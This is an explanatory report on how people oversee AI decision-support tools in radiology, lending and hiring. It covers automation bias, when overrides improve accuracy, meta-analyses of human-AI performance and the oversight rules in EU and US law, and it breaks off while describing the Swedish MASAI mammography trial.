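# Human oversight of AI decision support in healthcare, finance and management

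## What it means to oversee an AI's advice, and how success is measured

Decision support is software that gives a score, prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. A radiologist opens a scan and sees a suspicion score of 87 out of 100 beside it. A loan officer reads an application with an estimated default probability of 6%. A store manager sees a recommended price of €2.49 for strawberries that will spoil by the weekend. The radiologist still signs the report, the loan officer approves or refuses the loan, and the manager sets the price.

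Employers expect people who use AI advice to notice when the software is wrong. Human oversight is the assigned duty of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. How well people do this depends on the tool and the job in which they use it. Assessments of their performance also depend, more than one might expect, on how success is defined.

### Who oversees, and what they need

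*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity. An organisation has to pick people for it, train them and give them a place in its structure, so a worker who happens to catch a mistake does not count as an overseer. The framework has two layers. The task layer is the work itself, such as looking for a haemorrhage on a head CT with a tool that highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. The oversight layer consists of the people who monitor that work and can step in, such as a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses.

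In this scheme, user and overseer are roles, and one person can hold both. A radiologist who reads scans with the tool is a user. When she overrides a wrong output and reports the pattern to the people who maintain the tool, she is also overseeing it.

Oversight also happens at different speeds. In real-time oversight, a person deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight covers many outputs, as when a system designer watches for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) and eventually retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties; a hospital's compliance officer, for example, might use patient reports to order retraining. These distinctions matter because some harms are hard to see case by case. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues use job matching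 as an example in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the 2025 seminar where the framework began. They separate the risk of a bad individual match from the risk of long-term discrimination, which someone reviewing single matches could easily miss.

Assigning someone to oversee an AI does not make them effective at it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions an overseer has to meet. One is causal power, the ability to change what happens. An overseer whose stop button doesn't work lacks it, and so does a reviewer whose objections the organisation ignores by default. Another is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Someone with only a few seconds to react to each warning will rarely have it.

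Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person who monitors a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander, which is a familiar problem in research on job design. Finally, having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions and overwrites the system's output when it ranks people of colour highly lacks such intentions.

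A milder conflict of intentions can arise whenever the user is also the overseer. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must both invite the best candidates and correct unfairness in the system's evaluations. If she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper, her two duties conflict.

All four conditions can be met to different degrees. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify what degree is enough for a given job, even for the high-risk uses in which Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight. Determining whether an overseer is effective enough requires looking at her decisions.

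### Trust and reliance

Early studies mostly asked people how much they trusted a tool. Trust is an attitude, usually measured with a rating, whereas reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the tool's output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. She may also trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, which does not show whether she follows it at the right moments. After reviewing 22 experiments, they conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a tool when they should.

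Overreliance is following the tool when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Psychologists have a standard explanation for each. For overreliance it is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The idea comes from research on automated decision aids that predates today's AI. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition from that research, which describes the aid's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People who rely on a tool this way are not necessarily lazy, since it is rational to pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right. When nothing bad follows for a while, the result may be what the automation researchers Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

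Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The name comes from Dietvorst and colleagues, who reported in 2015 that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) lists it alongside alert fatigue, the medical version of underreliance, in which staff stop responding to warnings that come too often.

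It helps to separate how often people follow wrong advice from why they follow it, because the final decision alone doesn't reveal the reason. A doctor who follows wrong advice may have skipped her own examination, which would be automation bias, or she may have examined the patient carefully and reached the same wrong answer.

### When an override helps

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes/no cases, an AI alone is right in 90 and a worker alone in 80. These are the same figures as for a fictional hospital tool and its doctors in *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind. The worker judges each case first, then sees the AI's answer, then decides. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, her first answer will be right in 8 of the 10 cases that the AI gets wrong, and wrong in 18 of the 90 that it gets right. She keeps her first answer in all 8 cases where only she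 is right. Of the 18 where only the AI is right, she keeps her answer in 12 and switches to the AI's in 6.

| Worker's first judgement | AI's answer | Final decision | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 72 | both agree |
| right | wrong | right | 8 | worker corrects an AI error |
| wrong | right | right | 6 | worker accepts a correction |
| wrong | right | wrong | 12 | worker discards a right answer |
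| wrong | wrong | wrong | 2 | both make the same mistake |

An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. This worker makes 20 of them. Eight correct a wrong answer and 12 replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the pair scores 90 + 8 − 12 = 86. In general, joint performance (how well worker and tool do together) equals the AI's right answers, plus the errors the worker corrects, minus the right answers she discards. Overriding therefore raises the score above the AI's only if her corrections outnumber the right answers she discards. The rule holds with more than two possible answers, though an override can then also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the score unchanged.

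The rule becomes harder to satisfy as the AI becomes more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn by mistake. This worker corrects 80% of the AI's errors and overturns only 13% of its right answers. But the AI gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so in 100 cases she corrects 8 errors and introduces about 12. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *e* the share of its errors that the worker corrects, and *r* the share of its right answers that she overturns. She improves on the AI only if *e*(1 − *a*) > *ra*. When the AI is 90% accurate, *r* has to stay below a ninth of *e*. At 99%, it has to stay below a ninety-ninth.

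Disagreement alone is also not a good enough reason to override the AI. The worker's first judgement differs from the AI's answer in 26 of the 100 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those, so she needs some further sign that she is looking at one of the other 8. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that can predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but is useless to someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning. Gaube and colleagues treat the search for such signs as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until they justify stepping in. She can fail because a cue never reaches her screen, because she overlooks or misreads it, or because she sees one that is not there.

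Whether the pair's score of 86 counts as a success depends on the standard. One standard is beating the AI alone, which scores 90. The pair fails it, and more decisions would be right if nobody checked the AI. The other is not falling below the unassisted baseline, which is how well the same workers do without the tool. That baseline is 80, so the pair passes easily. Beating the AI alone matters most when full automation is a real option. Where law, ethics or safety rules it out, an employer is choosing between workers with the tool and workers without it, so the unassisted baseline is the relevant comparison.

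Even the amount of overreliance in the table depends on how it is counted. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, the worker overrelied in the 2 cases where she went along with a wrong answer. Under the newer "appropriateness" view, those cases don't count, since she would have made the same mistake unaided. She kept her answer in all 8 cases where only she was right at first, but switched in just 6 of the 18 where only the AI was. By that measure she never overrelied on the AI, and relied on it too little.

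Counting this way requires people to record a judgement before they see the AI's answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review had them do so. Making people judge first is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think for themselves, so the measurement may itself change how they respond to the advice. They may behave differently with a tool that shows its score as soon as they open the file.

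In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general version of the override rule and compare it with seven sets of decisions by clinicians, who judged first and then saw the output of a real or simulated AI. In three of the seven, clinicians using the AI performed better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In one of the other four, radiologists classifying knee lesions on MRI scans corrected 203 AI errors but discarded 249 correct AI answers, by the study's counts. Their accuracy was 77%, compared with 76% unaided and 80% for the AI alone. In one of the three successful cases, endoscopists judging video clips of colorectal lesions corrected 1,199 AI errors and discarded 424 correct AI answers. Their accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% unaided and 73% for the AI alone.

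The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four failures. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI suppresses the corrections a human might make. Their counts don't fit this explanation well, at least for the radiology and endoscopy studies. The radiologists corrected 66% of the AI's errors, compared with 42% for the endoscopists, but lost that advantage by rejecting 20% of its right answers, compared with about 5% for the endoscopists. That looks like underreliance, the same fault as in the worked example.

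### When some errors cost more than others

Everything so far treats errors as equal, and they seldom are. A missed tumour is worse than an unnecessary second scan. When a tool gives a probability, someone has to choose a threshold, the predicted risk above which to send an alert or take action. Call the risk *p*. Acting is a mistake if the feared event was not coming, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of doing nothing is *p* times the cost of a miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

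*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. A lender who forgoes €1,000 of profit by refusing a good borrower and loses €9,000 on a default has a threshold of 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 9,000), or 10%, so an applicant with a 6% default probability gets the loan.

This works only if the prediction is calibrated, meaning that events with a predicted chance of 20% happen about 20% of the time. If applicants with a predicted default risk of 6% default 15% of the time, the lender loses an average of €500 on each such loan even though it follows the formula correctly.

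The worker who scored 86 can also turn out to be an improvement on the AI's 90 when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose a missed tumour does 19 times the harm of a false alarm. If her 8 corrections all rescue missed tumours and her 12 bad overrides all raise false alarms, she prevents 152 units of harm and adds 12, so the pair does far better than the AI alone. If her corrections instead all remove false alarms and her bad overrides all miss tumours, she prevents 8 units and adds 228. Accuracy is the same in both cases, which is a reason to be careful with studies that report only accuracy.

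### What the experiments add up to

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, made both kinds of comparison across 106 experiments. They looked for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well the humans did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these yielded 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

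On average, human-AI combinations performed better than unassisted humans (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Vaccaro and colleagues use "synergy" to mean outperforming the better of the two. On that comparison, the effect was −0.27 for tasks in which people chose among set options, which is what most decision support involves, and 0.19 for tasks in which people created something. The estimate for creation tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and is not clearly different from zero.

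Results differed most by whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the sample shows this pattern with the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy of 73% held constant across tasks. Participants identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. In classifying birds, they went from 81% alone to 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. This hypothesis is consistent with the fact that overrides raise accuracy only when they correct more errors than they introduce.

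These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. The sample mixes doctors, students and online crowdworkers on tasks that researchers happened to choose. The results vary widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation in synergy to something other than sampling error. They also found signs of publication bias in the comparison with unassisted humans, so 0.64 is probably too high. Many of the experiments used a single accuracy measure, which does not distinguish a missed tumour from a false alarm.

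Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study gave people one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 told participants in any condition whether their answers had been right. Where people got explanations of the AI's output without such feedback, synergy was clearly negative (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback it was 0.3, but that estimate came from 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so this is a correlation. A causal link is plausible, though, since people can hardly learn when to distrust a tool if they never find out when it was wrong. Some real jobs also lack this feedback. For example, a loan officer who refuses an applicant does not learn whether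 the applicant would have repaid.

A later meta-analysis by the original team covers generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers by October 2026. The results barely changed. Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or AI alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. The team checked the agents' work on only 30 papers per step. A second AI system checked the figures extracted from another 30 papers and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. A bigger limitation for this report is that the team excluded simple predictive models, so the new figures apply much more to a doctor using a chatbot than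 to a loan officer using a credit score.

Most of this evidence also comes from people who have just started using a tool, and often from people outside the relevant profession. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi examined, only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use. Over months of use, a worker may grow complacent, start ignoring alerts, or learn where the tool tends to fail, and her first week with it is weak evidence of which will happen.

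## What the law asks of the person who reviews an AI recommendation

The EU's AI Act classes some decision support as high-risk regardless of who makes the final decision, and requires human oversight alongside other safeguards. Under EU data protection law and several US rules, by contrast, having a capable human reviewer can exempt a decision or product from the strictest requirements, so whether those requirements apply can depend on what counts as a real review. Most of these rules bind the reviewer's employer and the company that made the tool rather than the reviewer.

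### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article came through the amendments of July 2026 unchanged, and its current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseer to:

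- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically, especially when a system gives recommendations for people to decide on;
- interpret the output correctly, so that a loan officer knows, for instance, whether a score of 6 means a 6% chance of default or a place on a ten-point scale;
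- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Most of the list matches two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer, who must know enough and be able to change the outcome. The item on automation bias is weaker because it requires only that the overseer be aware of the tendency, and a person can know all about it and still follow wrong advice.

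Article 14 also warns against overreliance on a tool but does not mention underreliance. The worker in the earlier example could have had every power the article lists and still overridden the tool too often.

The Act prescribes a checking procedure only for remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act does not specify the form of the review for loans, job applications and scans.

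### What the employer has to do

Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital, bank or employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer may otherwise organise the work as it likes. The article sets no minimum time per case, so anyone challenging a bank that allows two minutes per application would have to rely on the vaguer ground that its reviewers lack "support".

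The deployer must also monitor the system in use. If following the provider's instructions may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. A bank that complies with the governance rules in financial services law is treated as meeting the monitoring duty.

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that may affect it and the provider's planned oversight measures. Before they first use a system, lenders that score individuals must also assess its effect on fundamental rights and describe how human oversight will work, but the Act sets no standard for how many errors reviewers should catch. A provider might need trials with users to show that people can oversee its system effectively, but none of these articles requires it to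 report how well people perform with the system or compare that with how well they perform without it.

### Which tools count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first covers a closed list of uses in Annex III of the AI Act, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. The second covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The May 2026 draft is not binding, but it is the most detailed official interpretation of which systems count as high-risk.

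| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes | Assesses a person's creditworthiness |
| Credit score for a company, from company data | No | The borrower is not a natural person |
| Tool mainly for detecting fraud in credit applications | No | Express exception |
| Ranking of job applicants for a recruiter | Yes | Evaluates candidates |
| Conversion of CVs into a common file format | Usually not | Preparatory task that does not evaluate anyone |
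| Diagnostic tool that reads scans | Generally yes | Medical device that an outside body must assess |
| Sorting of emergency calls by urgency | Yes | Listed in Annex III |
| Recommended prices for a store's stock | No | Not a listed use |

Adding a human reviewer does not take a tool out of the high-risk category. The European Commission gives the example of software that produces a "top 5" list of applicants for recruiters who are free to override it. The software is high-risk because its ranking is a primary input to the decision. In another example, a tool used in background checks on applicants is high-risk because its risk score heavily influences who advances, even though human review is formally part of the check.

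The human's role matters only in limited cases. A provider can claim an exemption by showing, for instance, that the system performs a narrow procedural task or only improves work a person has already finished. The provider cannot claim it if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates them using their personal data.

The credit category excludes scores for travel loans and premium credit cards, because the European Commission does not regard either as an essential service. It also excludes tools that only set the price of a loan, but it covers those that combine pricing with a credit assessment. As a result, Article 14 will protect applicants whose credit scores a bank analyst reviews but not people whose fraud alerts a colleague reviews, even though the two analysts may do much the same checking work.

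For products, the European Commission lists two conditions, and both must hold. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment meets both conditions, since the EU's Medical Device Regulation generally puts it in a class that needs such an assessment.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed exempting medical devices from the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements while keeping them nominally within the Act, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to leave devices fully covered, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. The amending regulation they adopted in July extends this lighter treatment only to machinery.

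### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the starting date for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Most of the standards are still missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

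Older tools may be exempt for much longer. If a vendor first sells a credit-scoring system in November 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it until someone significantly changes its design. The European Parliament and Council extend this exemption to later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The same regulation also softened a general duty that already applies to employers, who used to have to ensure that staff knew enough about AI and now have to take measures to support their learning.

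### When a score is already the decision

Until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the main EU safeguard for a loan applicant is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

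The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole for employers and lenders, who can have a person approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities tried to close it in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, which say that a token gesture does not count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

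The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

The Court held that the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, applicants could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score on the grounds that it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

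The legal test is therefore how much the lender relies on the score, not whether a loan officer is formally present. But the Court gave no figure for drawing "strongly" on a score, and how often lenders follow a score is an ambiguous measure of reliance. If a score is right for 90% of applicants, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 90% of the time, while a reviewer who never opens the file will agree with it 100% of the time. To tell the two apart, a lender has to look at the cases where the score was wrong, which it can do only for the loans it granted.

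The amending regulation of July 2026 did not change the GDPR. A separate Commission proposal of November 2025 would reword Article 22, partly to make the contract exception easier to rely on.

### Three American approaches

The US has no general equivalent of Article 14. Its rules for medicine, banking and employment each treat the reviewer's role differently.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software for health professionals does not count as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's decision. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

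The first criterion excludes a tool that reads mammograms, even if it explains its recommendations well. The last criterion matters for tools that work from patient records. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, said in its 2022 guidance that software should include a plain-language description of its logic, data and validation. The guidance also treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, partly because people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias. Under a January 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules merely because software offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

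The FDA's test is whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation. It does not require evidence that clinicians do so, or that they notice faults when they do. Experiments in which doctors received faulty AI advice give reason to doubt both.

Bank supervisors focused on the model rather than the individual decision. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from wrong or misused models. They asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. This is systemic oversight, in the terms used earlier, which a loan officer who reviews one application at a time does not provide.

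The 2011 guidance told banks to record their reasons for overriding a model and to track how the overridden cases turned out. It treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model needed revision. Article 14 does not require anyone to compare the results of overrides with the model's, although that comparison shows whether overrides help.

California defines human involvement more exactly than any of these. Its privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making took effect on 1 January 2026 and give businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. A business stays outside them if a person is involved who:

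- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second item improves on Article 14 because it requires the reviewer to do something, not just to be able to do it. It is also the hardest item to verify. A business that fails the test must tell people about the technology in advance, explain its use on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out.

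The rules exclude most decision support because the privacy agency in 2025 dropped draft language covering technology that substantially helped a human to decide. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that banks and hospitals hold under federal privacy laws, so the definition is likely to matter most in employment. Separate state anti-discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, do cover employment systems that merely facilitate a human decision. A California employer can therefore avoid the privacy agency's requirements by having a recruiter review each ranking, but still be liable if the ranking discriminates.

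### Green's objection

The best-known case against rules of this kind comes from the technology policy scholar Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. His argument has four steps:

1. Governments increasingly permit the use of algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
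2. People cannot reliably provide the oversight that these policies expect.
3. Requiring it therefore makes flawed tools look acceptable without making them safe.
4. It also shifts blame from the agencies and vendors that chose and built a tool to the front-line workers who use it.

He concludes that the promise of human oversight should not be enough to justify using an algorithm.

The first step is documented in the policies Green examined. Some prohibit decisions made solely by software, some require that staff keep the discretion to override it, and some require the human contribution to be "meaningful". For the second step, he cites experiments in which people follow wrong advice, override right advice, and get no better at telling the two apart when given explanations. A European experiment on discriminatory advice in hiring and lending has since added to this evidence.

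Human oversight can legitimise a tool. In a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, even though the defendant could not examine how the company calculated it. The court allowed this partly because the judge kept the discretion to disagree with the score.

The argument is strongest against rules that stop applying once a person reviews the AI's recommendation. If a recruiter who skims a ranking counts as human involvement, applicants lose their right to opt out and gain very little in return. The argument is weaker against the AI Act, which treats a tool as high-risk whoever reviews it and presents oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after requirements on data, accuracy and testing. But the Act still lets a provider count oversight as a safeguard without showing how well it works.

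Green's claim about human ability is also broader than the evidence supports. Some reviewers, such as the endoscopists described earlier, mostly help when they override the AI. Green needs only the weaker, well-supported claim that oversight often fails and that nobody knows in advance where. This is enough to make it unsafe to assume that oversight is always effective.

A different reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list others, such as giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person it affects and slowing a process down. An applicant may reasonably want to explain a gap in her CV to a person, even if the recruiter is no more accurate than the software. This justifies involving the recruiter, but not treating the recruiter as a safeguard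 against error. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which role they intend the human to play.

### Testing the pair, or needing it less

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that its proposed oversight works in practice, then submit its case to public review before using the tool. The natural equivalent for a bank or hospital is a trial that compares staff alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases, and counts misses and false alarms separately. The AI Act already requires providers to test a system before selling it, against measures they have set in advance. Testing staff and AI together would extend that duty to the people who use the system.

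Such a trial needs many cases. Suppose the worker from the earlier example makes 8 overrides that help and 12 that hurt in 100 cases. If her overrides were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. With 1,000 cases and a split of 80 to 120, it would occur less than 1% of the time. The trial needs even more cases when errors are rare, because a tool that is right 99% of the time makes only 10 errors in 1,000 cases. Testers can plant extra errors, but reviewers may then become more suspicious than they would be at work.

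The alternative is to design medical AI that depends less on a clinician's checking. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Primary care clinics can use its results to decide whether to refer a patient, without a specialist reading the images. The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after brief training. The system correctly identified 87% of the patients who had the disease and 91% of those who did not. The trial measured the whole procedure as ordinary clinics would run it. If a hospital plans to have doctors check every result, a tool's accuracy alone doesn't show how well the doctors and the tool will perform together.

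This approach suits a narrow question with a clear right answer and a safe next step, which here is a visit to an eye specialist. It suits sentencing or hiring much less well, because people disagree about the right answer. Someone would still oversee the device. Article 14 ties oversight measures to a system's risks, autonomy and context, so that person could be someone who tracks the device's error rate across many clinics and can withdraw it when the rate rises.

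## Radiologists reading mammograms and chest X-rays with an AI score

Unlike IDx-DR, which works without a specialist, most medical AI tools give a doctor information to consider. Radiology accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared by early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine. How radiologists use the output depends on the AI's role in the hospital. The hospital can use it to suggest an answer for every image, decide how many people look at an image, or take some images off the radiologist's list.

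### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists grade mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS, where low grades mean benign and high grades mean probable cancer. The grade helps determine whether a woman goes home, comes back for another scan or has a biopsy, but it isn't a diagnosis.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with what they were told was an AI system. The researchers simulated the AI, so they controlled when it was wrong. It suggested the right grade for each of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and the wrong grade for 12 of the next 40.

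| Experience | Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well. When it was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the grades right. That group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher.

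These figures are a poor guide to how often AI misleads radiologists in a clinic. No screening programme would knowingly accept a tool that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases (30%). If the inexperienced radiologists remained as accurate as before, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, they would grade 62% of mammograms correctly with that tool and 77% with one that erred 5% of the time. But their accuracy in each situation would probably change too. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion in almost every third case have many chances to become suspicious, and they might follow a larger share of the errors if errors were rare.

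The experiment also compares readings with right and wrong AI suggestions, not readings with and without AI. Radiologists would have misgraded some of those mammograms unaided, so the AI did not cause the whole drop from 80% to 20%. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, finds similar limits in the wider evidence that relying on AI harms diagnosis. That evidence comes from single studies or weak designs, which don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

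### Whether experience protects

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. The AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) on some scans that had none. Inexperienced readers rated those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The false marks clearly changed people's answers here, though the groups were tiny.

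Eye-tracking gives some idea of how incorrect AI results mislead readers. In a mammography experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also fixated less often and for less time on those cases. The AI's answer partly replaced the readers' own search, which is automation bias in the strict sense.

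In an experiment with 20 radiology residents (doctors still training in the specialty), the residents' trust in the AI did not match their reliance on it. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave them 15 invented cases described in text, without images. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents in years four and five, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, did about equally well with right and wrong estimates (90.7% and 89.3%).

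The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The senior residents' median rating was 5 for right estimates and 1 for wrong ones, while the junior residents' medians were 4 and 3. So the juniors trusted wrong estimates a little less than right ones, but often followed them anyway.

Experience helped radiologists resist wrong advice in all the experiments that compared experience levels. But a radiologist who ignored the tool completely would also avoid its errors, and a good reader needs to use its correct advice as well.

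### Using the score to decide who reads

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed the second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

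1. The software, Transpara, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. About a tenth of examinations should land on each score, so a score of 8 is a rank and not an 80% chance of cancer.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 go to one radiologist. Those with a score of 10 go to two, and the second can see what the first decided.
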